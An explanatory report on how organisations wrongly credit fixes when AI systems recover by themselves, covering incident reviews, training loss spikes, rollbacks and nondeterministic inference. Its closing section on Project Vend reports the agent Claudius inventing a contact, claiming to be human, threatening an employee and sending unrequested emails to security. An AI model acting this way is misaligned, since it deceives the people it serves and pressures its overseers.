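# How organisations draw false causal lessons when AI systems fail and then recover on their own

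## What a false lesson from a recovery is

A false lesson from a recovery is a mistaken belief about why a failing system started working again. It usually forms when a system fails, someone changes something, the system returns to normal, and the organisation concludes that the change fixed it. Doctors have long known this problem because many illnesses pass without treatment. It also occurs with AI systems, since many of their failures end without anyone's help.

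In an invented case, a company's chatbot begins to give muddled answers at noon. At two o'clock the engineers restart one of the servers that run it, and by three the answers are normal. A week later the company writes a post-incident review (or postmortem), an account of the failure, its causes, its repair and the changes that should follow. In the review, the company credits the restart with the recovery, and it adds a step to the instructions for on-call staff telling them to restart the server when answers go bad.

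The muddled answers are the failure. The restart is the fix, or remediation, meaning any action people take to end a failure, such as a restart, a patch, a changed prompt or a return to an earlier version. The counterfactual is how the chatbot would have behaved between two and three if the engineers had left it alone, which nobody at the company saw. A self-recovery is a recovery that would have happened without human action, whether or not people acted. If the chatbot's answers would have become normal anyway, its recovery was a self-recovery, and the belief that the restart ended the failure is false credit.

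### What a before-and-after record can settle

In their textbook chapter *Causality*, the economist Guido Imbens and the statistician Donald Rubin work through the same puzzle with a headache and an aspirin. The headache may or may not be gone in an hour if you take the tablet, and it may or may not be gone if you don't, which gives four possibilities. For the chatbot, with three o'clock as the moment of judgement, they look like this:

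| | The restart had no effect | The restart had an effect |
|---|---|---|
| **The chatbot would have recovered untouched** | Normal at three: a self-recovery | Still failing at three: the restart prolonged the failure |
| **The chatbot would not have recovered untouched** | Still failing at three: the restart was useless | Normal at three: the restart ended the failure |

The company knows that the answers were normal at three. This rules out the cases where the fault continued despite the restart or the restart did harm. Either the system recovered on its own or the restart fixed it, and the timeline of the incident is the same in both cases.

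Whether the restart ended the failure depends on the time being considered. If the chatbot would have recovered by itself at five o'clock, restarting it at three ended the failure two hours early for users. A review that credits a fix with shortening a failure in this way is correct.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment on a single unit as Y<sub>t</sub> − Y<sub>c</sub>, where Y<sub>t</sub> is the outcome with the treatment and Y<sub>c</sub> is the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both on the same unit, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. A before-and-after comparison uses the state of the chatbot at two o'clock in place of the missing Y<sub>c</sub> at three. This is sound only if the untreated outcome does not depend on when one measures it, an assumption Holland calls temporal stability. For a light switch,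 the assumption is so plausible that we never notice making it. But if the light has been flicking on and off for no apparent reason, Holland points out, someone who flicks the switch can no longer be sure what the switch did. Many AI failures also come and go for no apparent reason.

Medical trials can measure how much patients improve without treatment by leaving some of them untreated. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) pooled 37 trials that had randomly assigned patients to a treatment, a placebo or nothing. Treated patients improved by 1.01 standard deviations on average, patients on placebo by 0.44, and patients who received nothing by 0.24. So about a quarter of the improvement that followed treatment also occurred without it. That quarter includes regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be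 followed by a more ordinary one. The treatments were mostly psychological or physical, and there is no reason to expect the same fraction in software. But the trials do show that a treatment can work and still get credit for more improvement than it caused.

### Self-recovery in practice

Sometimes engineers can explain a self-recovery completely. Böschen (2023) describes one such case in *Responding to and Learning from Distributed Incidents*. Booking.com had just upgraded GitLab, the system in which it stores source code and runs automated jobs, when users complained that their jobs would not start. The system recovered exactly one hour after the outage began, while the team was still investigating. The team did not know whether the outage would happen again, so they kept looking. They found in the source code that the machines that run the jobs disable themselves for an hour after the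 central server refuses three consecutive requests. During the upgrade, the team had put that server into a maintenance mode in which it refuses their requests. The logs were consistent with this explanation, since jobs had resumed exactly an hour after the team switched the mode off.

Suppose someone had restarted an unrelated database at minute 58. The timeline would then have shown what looked like a fix, followed by a prompt recovery, and the team would have had much less reason to look for a timer.

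At the software company Honeycomb, nobody noticed a failure while it lasted. New servers rejected requests because they had stored an empty value where an access key should have been, and the errors stopped once a database migration finished. Honeycomb's *Incident Report* describes an investigation that took place a week later. AI services run on the same kind of infrastructure, though neither of these failures involved an AI model.

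Two studies of Microsoft's AI services give some idea of how common such endings are. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) classified high-severity incidents from June 2020 to February 2024, excluding false alarms, and found that 19.7% ended in self-recovery, for instance because the software automatically retried a failed operation. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025. In 75 of them (48%), staff only monitored the incident, a response the researchers associate with transient or self-healing failures.

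Both figures count incidents in which nobody claimed a fix, so neither is a rate of false credit. Ranganathan and colleagues classified each incident by the first action that was effective, and recorded 14 as restarts. The counts don't show how many of those 14 would have ended without any action.

### Training, serving and agents

The same uncertainty appears at each stage of an AI system's life, though what breaks and what counts as a fix differ from stage to stage.

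An AI model learns from examples during training, when an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes pre-training, which gives the model broad knowledge and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, from post-training, which refines the model for particular uses. Failures are routine at the scale of pre-training, according to *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating faults in training clusters. Developers therefore save checkpoints, copies of the model in training from which they can resume. A checkpoint includes the weights, the state of the adjusting algorithm and the starting values of the random number generators, according to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling the performance of training runs.

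When a training run breaks down, engineers try to find the faulty machine or connection, deal with it, and restart from the last good checkpoint. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a blunter policy of restarting the whole job from the previous checkpoint after any failure of the training machines. In one large run, this meant repeating at most two training steps each time. The policy is a sensible way to save time, but a full restart resets many things at once, so its success is weak evidence about what was wrong.

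Serving a model means running it for users. In the system that Ranganathan and colleagues describe, a gateway receives each request, a load balancer chooses where to send it, and an inference engine loads the weights and produces the answer. (Inference means using a model after training.) A user who asks the same question twice may reach a faulty machine the first time and a healthy one the second.

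Chance also affects the answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that Claude models compute a probability for each possible next word, and the software then draws a word at random from the more likely ones. The same question can therefore produce a good answer and then a poor one even though nothing in the system has changed.

An AI agent is a model that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or command line. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so a mistake early in a session can cause later steps to fail, and the problem may disappear when the user starts a new session.

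### Needless fixes, wrong reasons and hidden symptoms

The simplest of these errors is crediting a needless fix, which is hard to prove outside experiments. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI agents keep online services running, provides a clear example because its software inserts faults into test services and removes them on a schedule, whether or not the agent has repaired them. In one run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made two useless configuration changes and attempted a patch that the test system rejected. At minute 52 it made the correct repair, a rollback to an earlier version, but the software removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback could take effect. Anyone who had only the timeline would wrongly conclude that the rollback had ended the fault.

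A fix can also work for a reason other than the one people give, just as aspirin relieves headaches that were not caused by a lack of aspirin. The restart in the invented incident might have helped because it closed a bad network connection, while the company blames a shortage of memory in its review and buys more. Chen and colleagues found that one symptom can have several different causes, and that the fix is a poor guide to which one was responsible. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents they studied, but staff resolved only 7.6% of incidents by changing code, since quicker measures such as rollbacks were available.

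*SREGym* (2026), another test of AI repair agents, shows how a wrong explanation can persist. In one problem, the fault was an invalid database password. The agents often blamed a low memory limit instead, although they had seen that the network connection to the database worked and the application's connection failed. Once an agent had written down a possible cause, it interpreted later evidence as support for it. Adding memory cannot correct a password, so the mistake was bound to come out in this case. If the service had happened to recover just after the memory increase, the mistake might have gone unnoticed.

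Masking hides a fault's symptom while its cause remains. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for an occasional bug in the code that picks the next word. In late August 2025 they rewrote that code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug, which sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most probable words return completely wrong results. Anthropic wrote that the workaround had been "inadvertently masking" this bug.

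A change can mask a bug even when nobody intends it as a fix. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a bug that made the agent forgetful and repetitive by deleting its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, and staff missed it even when they tested the public version. A user who closed the program and started a new session would have found the agent working normally again, although the bug was still there.

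People can also overcorrect and dismiss a fix that worked. The fact that a failure could have ended by itself is not evidence that it did. In another *SRE-Marathon* run, an agent rolled back a faulty service at minute 65, and the service was healthy by minute 70. The fault was due to end at minute 72 anyway, so a sceptic who knew only about the schedule might wrongly give the rollback no credit.

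Before-and-after evidence also varies in strength. Ranganathan and colleagues report that one customer's rate of timeout errors fell from 2.72% to 0.47% after engineers changed how the service keeps long connections open. They checked that no other repair or capacity increase overlapped with the change, and saw similar improvements for other customers who received it. They claim only a "directional association", which seems right, but this is much better evidence of a cause than one restart followed by one recovery.

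### What the error costs

One harm of a false lesson is wasted effort. Ranganathan and colleagues note that even incidents that staff only monitored took up their time. A needless fix takes more time, and staff keep doing it once it is in the instructions.

More seriously, the fault remains. If Böschen's team had credited a restart with the recovery, their upgrade procedure would have kept the step that disabled the machines, and the next upgrade could have stopped everyone's jobs for another hour. Anthropic's workaround hid the deeper bug for about eight months.

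The error also makes people overconfident. Suppose that eight in ten of the invented chatbot's bad spells end within an hour without intervention, and that restarting a server does nothing. Staff who restart it every time will see the chatbot recover within an hour in about eight incidents out of ten, so the restart will look like a dependable cure. They will never see a spell end without a restart. When a failure will not end on its own, they will restart the server and spend the first hour waiting for that to help.

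## Training runs that recover from loss spikes

Training runs provide unusually good evidence about self-recovery, because developers log the model's error, or loss, at every step and can restart from an earlier checkpoint. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, and developers average this over the tokens in a step. A loss of 0.9 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 41%. A loss spike is a sudden and often brief jump in the loss. In one run the loss went from about 0.9 to about 18, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about one in 66 million.

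Developers often respond to a loss spike by restarting from a checkpoint. Whether the restart caused the recovery depends on what the loss would have done if they had let the run continue.

### Why a spike can end by itself

At each step, the algorithm that adjusts the weights (the optimizer) processes a batch of text and computes a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased. Most developers of large language models use an optimizer called Adam or a close variant. For a weight θ with gradient g<sub>t</sub> at step t, Adam keeps two running averages:

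m<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>1</sub>m<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − β<sub>1</sub>)g<sub>t</sub>

v<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>2</sub>v<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − β<sub>2</sub>)g<sub>t</sub>²

It then changes the weight:

θ<sub>t</sub> = θ<sub>t−1</sub> − α m̂<sub>t</sub> / (√v̂<sub>t</sub> + ε)

Here α is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, which matters only early in training. The average of past gradients, m, is called momentum. Dividing by √v keeps the steps a similar size whether a weight's gradients are usually large or small. But v is an average over the past, so when gradients suddenly grow, the divisor is too small for a while and the steps are too big.

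Take a weight whose gradient has been 1 for a long time, so that v is also 1. The gradient then jumps to 10 and stays there. With β<sub>2</sub> = 0.95, and using the current gradient in place of m to leave momentum out, v after k steps is 0.95<sup>k</sup> + 100(1 − 0.95<sup>k</sup>), and the step is 10/√v times its normal size:

| Steps since the jump | v | Step size relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
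| 1 | 5.95 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 23.4 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 64.5 | 1.2 |

The step returns to normal size without anyone intervening, even though the gradient is still ten times larger. If the gradient then drops back to 1 after the twentieth step, v is too large instead, and the next step is only about 0.13 times the normal size. A slower average makes the overshoot worse. With β<sub>2</sub> = 0.999, the first step is 9.5 times normal and the twentieth is still 5.8 times normal.

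Momentum changes these numbers a lot because m lags too, and the two lags nearly cancel in this example. With the common setting β<sub>1</sub> = 0.9, the step never exceeds about 1.1 times normal. But real gradients are noisier. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) points out that the gradients of a well-trained weight keep changing sign, so they partly cancel in m and ordinary steps are smaller than α. A series of large gradients in one direction doesn't cancel. If the earlier signs were purely random, five gradients in the same direction, each ten times the normal size, produce a step three to four times the usual size.

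The lag explains how a spike can end by itself, but the spike may also continue. Oversized steps move the weights and so change the next gradients, which may be worse.

Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues (2026), in *COPUS*, describe loss spikes with a known trigger. Their system increases the batch size and learning rate together during training, while Adam's average of squared gradients still reflects the earlier gradients. The steps are too large for stable training until the average catches up. Every spike they saw while training models with 3 to 32 billion weights was narrow and ended within a few steps without intervention.

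### Brief spikes and wide ones

Developers sort spikes by how long they last. *K2-V2* (2025), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on a model with 70 billion weights, distinguishes narrow spikes, which often correct themselves, from wide ones, which the team treats as signs that training is diverging. The team's software restarted the run only if every loss in a recent window was above one threshold and the highest was above a second, stricter one. This prevented restarts triggered by a single bad step or by a stretch of slightly raised but stable loss.

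*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by Ant Group's Ling Team, makes the same distinction. In the team's experience, narrow spikes do little harm, but wide ones can lower a model's benchmark scores to close to the level of random guessing.

Width is a sensible criterion for restarting a run, but it relies on a prediction that wide spikes won't recover. Restarting ends the old branch, so nobody learns how long the spike would have lasted. If developers always restart after ten bad steps, they will never see a spike recover on the eleventh, and so will find no counterexamples to their belief that wide spikes don't recover.

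A rollback can still be the right decision when the loss would have recovered on its own, because a model can be harmed even if its loss returns to normal. The K2 Team rolled back training after wide spikes partly because some of them had hurt the model's performance on later tasks.

A model's abilities can also dip and return while the loss stays normal. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six newer models, describes a model with 3.7 billion weights whose scores on two benchmarks fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points partway through a later stage of training, without a loss spike. By the next checkpoint the team tested, both scores were higher than before the drop. The team mentions no intervention. If someone had adjusted the training data after the drop, the adjustment would have looked very effective.

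### Divergences that arrive late

Some training runs do not recover from loss spikes. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (October 2026), Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues described "time-bomb" spikes, in which a run looks healthy for most of training and then deteriorates irreversibly. They trained two models with 404 million weights at different learning rates. The loss curves were nearly identical for most of the run, until the loss of the model with the higher rate began a sustained rise.

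They trace the problem to the model's last layer, which gives every token i in the vocabulary a score z<sub>i</sub>, called a logit. The model converts the scores into probabilities with the formula p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>z<sub>j</sub></sup>. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels. Over a long run, Adam's separate scaling of each weight makes the average logit drift, which would be harmless in exact arithmetic.

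But developers usually compute these scores (logits) in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gaps between representable numbers grow as the numbers get larger. The gap is about 0.008 near 1, 0.5 near 100, and 4 near 1,000. Logits of 1,000 and 1,001 would therefore both be rounded to 1,000. This rounding error (quantization error) grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

To test the explanation, the researchers trained models with 28 million weights at three levels of numerical precision in the last layer. Runs with the lowest precision failed first, runs with the usual mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers failed later, and all five runs with 32-bit numbers stayed stable. Three other fixes, including a simpler optimizer for the last layer alone, also prevented the failure in five runs each. This is good evidence that the fixes worked, since similar runs without them failed.

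A restart would probably help much less. A checkpoint from shortly before the rise already contains the drifted weights, so the resumed run would start with a normal loss and then probably fail again. Developers who judged the restart by its first few hundred steps could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had fixed the problem.

### Restarting and skipping data

One well-known remedy comes from PaLM, a 2022 Google language model with 540 billion weights. Its developers saw roughly 20 loss spikes, according to Sakip and colleagues. Each time, the developers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they skipped several hundred batches per spike.

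The obvious lesson, that the skipped data were bad, cannot by itself explain PaLM's loss spikes. When PaLM's developers trained on the same batches from different checkpoints, the spikes did not reappear. The developers suspected that rare combinations of particular batches with a particular state of the optimizer caused the spikes. This still leaves open whether skipping the data was necessary. One could test that by restarting from the checkpoint before the spike, skipping nothing, and seeing whether the spike came back.

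Meta published a logbook of its training run for OPT-175B, another 2022 model. Sakip and colleagues report that the developers met similar instabilities and lowered the learning rate before restarting. A lower rate makes every step smaller, so it could plausibly help. But because the restart and the lower rate came together, a stable run afterwards does not show how much each contributed.

In 2026, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues tested skipping batches as a response to brief loss spikes. They trained a model with 162 million weights in a configuration that often produced such spikes. Their software skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average and restored an earlier optimizer state. The spikes returned a few steps later. Each skip would have looked like a success to anyone who stopped checking before then.

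They also tried leaving individual tokens out of the loss calculation. Excluding as few as 0.2% of tokens, those with extreme losses, removed the major spikes but not whatever made the model prone to them, and the model then learned less well overall.

A single preceding token can be enough to trigger a large error. At the peak of a spike, the model had to complete the word "Commandery" after the token "Command". It gave an enormous score to "ible", and the loss on the target token was 610. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma and kept the same target, the loss dropped to 12.7. An engineer who found the original sentence in the training data might reasonably have blamed and deleted it.

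Adding adjustable scaling factors to the layers that keep the model's internal values within a normal range worked much better. In five pairs of otherwise matching runs, every run without these factors had spikes, while every run with them trained smoothly. Together with the skipping experiment, this result is about as close as research on loss spikes comes to demonstrating a false lesson. However, the researchers used small models, which they deliberately trained at high learning rates, and they warn that the findings may not fully transfer to larger runs.

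### Automatic remedies

Large training runs now often use software to handle spikes automatically. When the Ling Team's system detects a spike, it skips the update and returns the data to a random later batch. If the spike persists, the system lowers the learning rate for that step. Retrying the data is better than discarding them, because if they cause no spike the second time, they were probably not the whole cause of the first. The team's main evidence for the method is a comparison of loss curves before and after they applied it, which cannot show how many of the skipped spikes would have ended within a few steps anyway.

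ZClip shrinks unusually large gradients before they change the weights. Developers have long capped the gradient's overall size at a fixed value, but gradients tend to shrink during training, so a fixed limit of 1.0 can become too loose. ZClip tracks the recent mean μ and standard deviation σ of the gradient's size. If the current size is z standard deviations above the mean, and z is greater than 2.5, ZClip reduces it to μ + (2.5²/z)σ. For example, if the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.05, a gradient of size 0.9 has a z of 14. A fixed limit of 1.0 would not change it, but ZClip would cut it to about 0.22.

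Kumar and colleagues compared three runs of a billion-weight model at the same high learning rate. The runs with no limit and with a fixed limit diverged early, while the run with ZClip remained stable. Because the runs otherwise had the same settings, this comparison is stronger evidence than a before-and-after curve. It supports the method as a whole but can't show that any particular intervention prevented a spike.

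### The spikes in K2-Horizon

*K2-Horizon* is especially useful because the K2 Team counted spikes on the branches they abandoned as well as in the final model's history. The largest of the six models has 375 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The team trained it in two phases of 210,000 and 240,000 steps.

To count spikes afterwards, they compared the loss y<sub>t</sub> at each step with the median m<sub>t</sub> of a recent window covering 1% of the run:

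z<sub>t</sub> = (y<sub>t</sub> − m<sub>t</sub>) / (1.4826 × MAD<sub>t</sub>)

This m<sub>t</sub> is unrelated to Adam's. MAD<sub>t</sub> is the median distance between the losses in the window and their own running medians, and multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. An episode starts when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps. One single-step spike raised the loss from 0.89 to 1.07, a jump about 15 times the usual fluctuation, and training continued unaffected.

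In phase 1, the team counted 83 episodes on the accepted run (the chain of segments that led to the final model) and 184 on branches they later erased. Half of the episodes on the accepted run lasted four steps or fewer. In phase 2, they counted 71 episodes on the accepted run and 38 on erased branches.

The 83 accepted episodes may not all be self-recoveries, because the report does not specify which ones the team left untreated. The team's standard response to a spike was to resume from the latest checkpoint. If the resumed run spiked again and then continued, the accepted run could include that second spike even though the team had restarted training. A fixed limit on gradient size also applied throughout and took effect on about 1.5% of phase-1 steps. Still, many of these spikes were so short that self-recovery is the most likely explanation.

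The 184 erased episodes include repeats. When the team replayed the same steps and the loss spiked again, they counted it as another episode, so a few difficult stretches of training may account for a large share of the total.

During the run, a separate program checked the last 35 minutes of losses every 30 minutes. It rolled the run back if ten consecutive steps were all above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2. The published rule doesn't check whether the loss has since returned to normal, so the loss could spike for ten steps, recover, and still trigger a rollback at the next check. In that case, anyone who saw only the rollback and the normal loss after it would wrongly think the rollback came before the recovery.

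The team rolled back past the latest checkpoint 40 times, 35 of them after a loss spike. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens of training. In one case, the loss began to rise at step 84,114, reached 5.4, and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. It was below 2 but still higher than normal when the branch ended at step 84,547. The team resumed from step 82,001, and the rollback let it train through the same steps without a spike. It is unknown whether the old branch would have recovered fully if it had continued.

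Rollbacks fell from 13.8 per 100,000 steps in phase 1 to 4.6 in phase 2. Between the phases, the team had changed the data, discarded the optimizer's running averages, and raised the learning rate gradually from near zero again. Any of these changes might have helped, or none of them. Spikes can also become rarer as training continues. In *K2-V2*, where the learning rate declined during training, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of the run. A remedy introduced halfway through such a run would be followed by fewer spikes even if it had no effect.

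### The repeated resumes near steps 199,500 and 200,500

Late in phase 1, the team accidentally ran something close to a replay experiment. The loss jumped to about 18 near step 199,555, and the run restarted from the checkpoint saved at step 199,500. It resumed from that checkpoint ten times in all. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and the loss spiked in five of them within the next few steps.

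A random hardware fault would be unlikely to occur at the same few steps five times. The saved state and the upcoming data evidently made a spike likely but not certain, since one attempt passed those steps without one.

The team then rolled back further, to step 196,000. The new run passed the troublesome steps without a spike, and so did four later resumes at step 199,500. The team writes that only the deeper rollback "broke the pattern". *K2-Horizon* does not report which checkpoint those four resumes loaded, so it is unclear how much credit the deeper rollback deserves.

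The run saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so the replay from step 196,000 would normally have written a new one at step 199,500. The four resumes probably used this new checkpoint, since loading the old one would have discarded a state that had just passed the difficult stretch. But the old one may still have been available, because the team's earlier monitoring system backed up checkpoints when it detected a spike, and the new system follows its design. The team's published training logs might show which checkpoint the resumes used.

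If the four resumes used a rewritten checkpoint, they inherited their state from the deeper rollback. Their success would then support the idea that the rollback put the model and optimizer into a state that could get through those steps. But they are not four independent tests of the rollback, because they all depend on the same replay.

If the four later successful runs started from the old checkpoint, the deeper rollback was not needed to get past the spike. Runs from that checkpoint had previously failed five times out of six. With a one-in-six chance of success each time, four successes in a row would happen about once in 1,300 tries, so something else had probably changed, perhaps a machine or a software setting. In that case, crediting the rollback with the recovery could well be a mistake.

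Even on the more favourable reading, the rollback did not end the instability. Spikes returned near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and again near step 200,520. After that last spike, the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, but it got past the problem only after a rollback to step 200,000. This resembles what happened when Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues skipped batches in their small models, although nobody has shown that the cause was the same.

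The K2 Team deliberately let the monitoring software resume from the same checkpoint any number of times, so that repeated failures would alert an engineer, who could then decide how far to go back.

### What a resumed run can prove

A resumed run is a form of replay, and what it reveals about a spike depends on what changed between the two attempts:

| Resumed run | What it supports | What it leaves open |
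|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint and data, no spike | The saved state and the data did not make the spike inevitable | Whether chance or a hardware fault made the difference |
| Same checkpoint and data, repeated spikes at the same step | The state and the data together make a spike likely | What in the state or the data is responsible |
| Earlier checkpoint, same data, no spike | The data alone are not enough to cause the spike | Whether another try from the later checkpoint would also have passed |
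| Same checkpoint, some data skipped, no spike | The run can continue without those data | Whether the spike would have returned with them |

None of these results shows what the abandoned branch would have done. A spike that does not recur on replay might also have recovered within five steps on the original branch. Developers can find out directly only by letting a copy of that branch continue. This takes little compute for a model with 162 million weights but a great deal for one with 375 billion, so developers of the largest models will usually have to decide without knowing.

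Teams can at least count attempts. If the K2 Team had restarted once and had a clean run, they could not have known whether the checkpoint at step 199,500 was bad or the first attempt was unlucky. After five of six attempts spiked, they had good reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint, and could roughly estimate how often the run would have avoided a spike if they had not.

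## Deployed models and agents that fail intermittently

Developers can resume a training run from a checkpoint and see whether a loss spike returns. Engineers who run a deployed model can rarely repeat a failure this way, because they can't recreate the mix of other users' requests the system was handling at the time. They usually send the failed request again. If the answer is good, they may credit whatever they changed in between, although deployed systems can stop failing for several reasons unrelated to any repair.

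### Why the same request can fail and then succeed

Random sampling is the most familiar reason that models fail intermittently, and a user who rewords a question also gets a new random draw. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Engineers can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token.

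A model's answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes to make full use of the chips. A request can therefore produce slightly different numbers on a busy server than on a quiet one. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks.

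The researchers asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is strong evidence that changes in the order of addition had caused the differences.

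A single different token can change the rest of a model's answer. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch most pairs diverged almost completely.

Fixing the order of addition slows processing considerably. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, a single request that needed a repeatable answer slowed the whole batch of 11 from 931 tokens per second to about 415. They suggest this is why developers mostly use the method for debugging and verification. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a faster method, which processes each prompt separately and then pads the batches to a fixed size. They also note that two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, can still give batch-dependent answers in their standard form.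 *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed doesn't solve this, because a seed controls only the sampling.

Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer at midday, and an engineer adds a sentence to its instructions and tests it again in the evening. The batches are probably smaller by then. Adding any sentence also slightly changes the model's calculations, which alone could change the result when two options are nearly tied. A correct answer in the evening would therefore give the engineer no reason to expect the sentence to help with other questions.

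Servers can also recover from heavy load on their own. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent a third more sessions to a server for AI agents for ten minutes. The server recovered within twenty minutes without intervention.

Some faults are confined to one machine and seem to disappear when the work moves elsewhere. Fluidstack, which operates AI computing clusters, describes a customer's job that ran slowly only some of the time. Its engineers repeatedly ran a short benchmark on different sets of machines. Most results were close together, but a minority were slightly slower, and the slower sets always included the same machine. One of that machine's internal connections had automatically dropped to a reduced width after a series of errors. Restarting the customer's job might have moved it to other machines and restored its speed, but the next job on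 the faulty machine would have been slow.

An AI agent can also recover when its context changes. The context is the text the model receives at each step, including the agent's earlier output. An early mistake can drop out of the context when old messages no longer fit or when the user starts a new session. Engineers who edit an agent's instructions and then restart it also clear its context, so either change could explain a recovery.

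### How many clean trials it takes

If a fault affects each request independently with probability p, the chance that n requests in a row show no failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For a fault that affects 1% of requests, the chance of 50 requests in a row without a failure is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 60%, even if nobody has fixed it.

To reject a failure rate of 1% at the 95% level, engineers need enough clean trials that such a run would happen less than 5% of the time if the rate were still 1%. This requires n to be greater than ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, which is 298.1, so they need 299 clean trials. The number is roughly three divided by the failure rate:

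| Failure rate | Chance of 50 clean trials if nothing was fixed | Clean trials needed to reject this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 7.7% | 59 |
| 1% | 60.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 2,995 |

Fifty clean trials are still some evidence that a fix worked. Suppose a team thinks its fix is equally likely to have completely removed a fault that occurs in 1% of trials or to have done nothing. After 50 clean trials, the team should raise its estimate that the fix worked from 50% to about 62%, and after 299, to about 95%.

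Even 299 clean trials don't prove that the fault is gone. If the fix only halved the failure rate, to 0.5%, the team would still see 299 clean trials about 22% of the time. The trials also don't show that the fix caused any improvement, because the failure rate might have fallen when the load dropped.

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, but real faults often come in clusters. Suppose one server in a hundred is broken and fails every request, and the load balancer always sends a given user to the same server. Overall, 1% of requests fail. A tester who sends 299 requests from one account has a 99% chance of seeing no failures, because they all go to the same server, which is probably healthy. Using ten accounts with randomly assigned servers reduces that chance only to about 90%. The tester would need 299 accounts to have the chance of detecting the fault that the calculation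 gives for 299 requests.

Faults can cluster in time too. A fault might occur only during periods that add up to 1% of the week, or about 100 minutes. Engineers who sent 299 requests within five minutes on a quiet evening would then learn little more than if they had sent one. They would learn much more by spreading the requests across machines, sessions and hours, and including the conditions in which users first reported the fault.

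### Project Vend and the agent that claimed to be human

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices, and talked to customers, mostly Anthropic employees, over Slack. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

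On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". That night, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in *The Simpsons*, in person to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. It then began to write as though it were human.

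The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or make deliveries. Claudius responded by trying to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Claudius eventually noted that it was 1 April, April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a fictitious meeting with Anthropic security, at which it was told that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was human. Claudius gave employees this explanation, stopped claiming to be a person, and went back to running the shop.

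Anthropic wrote that it was not entirely clear why the episode had happened or "how Claudius was able to recover". It said parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive, as Claudius had been told it was using email when it was really using Slack, but it did not know what had triggered the confusion. It suggested only that the date "seemed to provide it with a pathway out".

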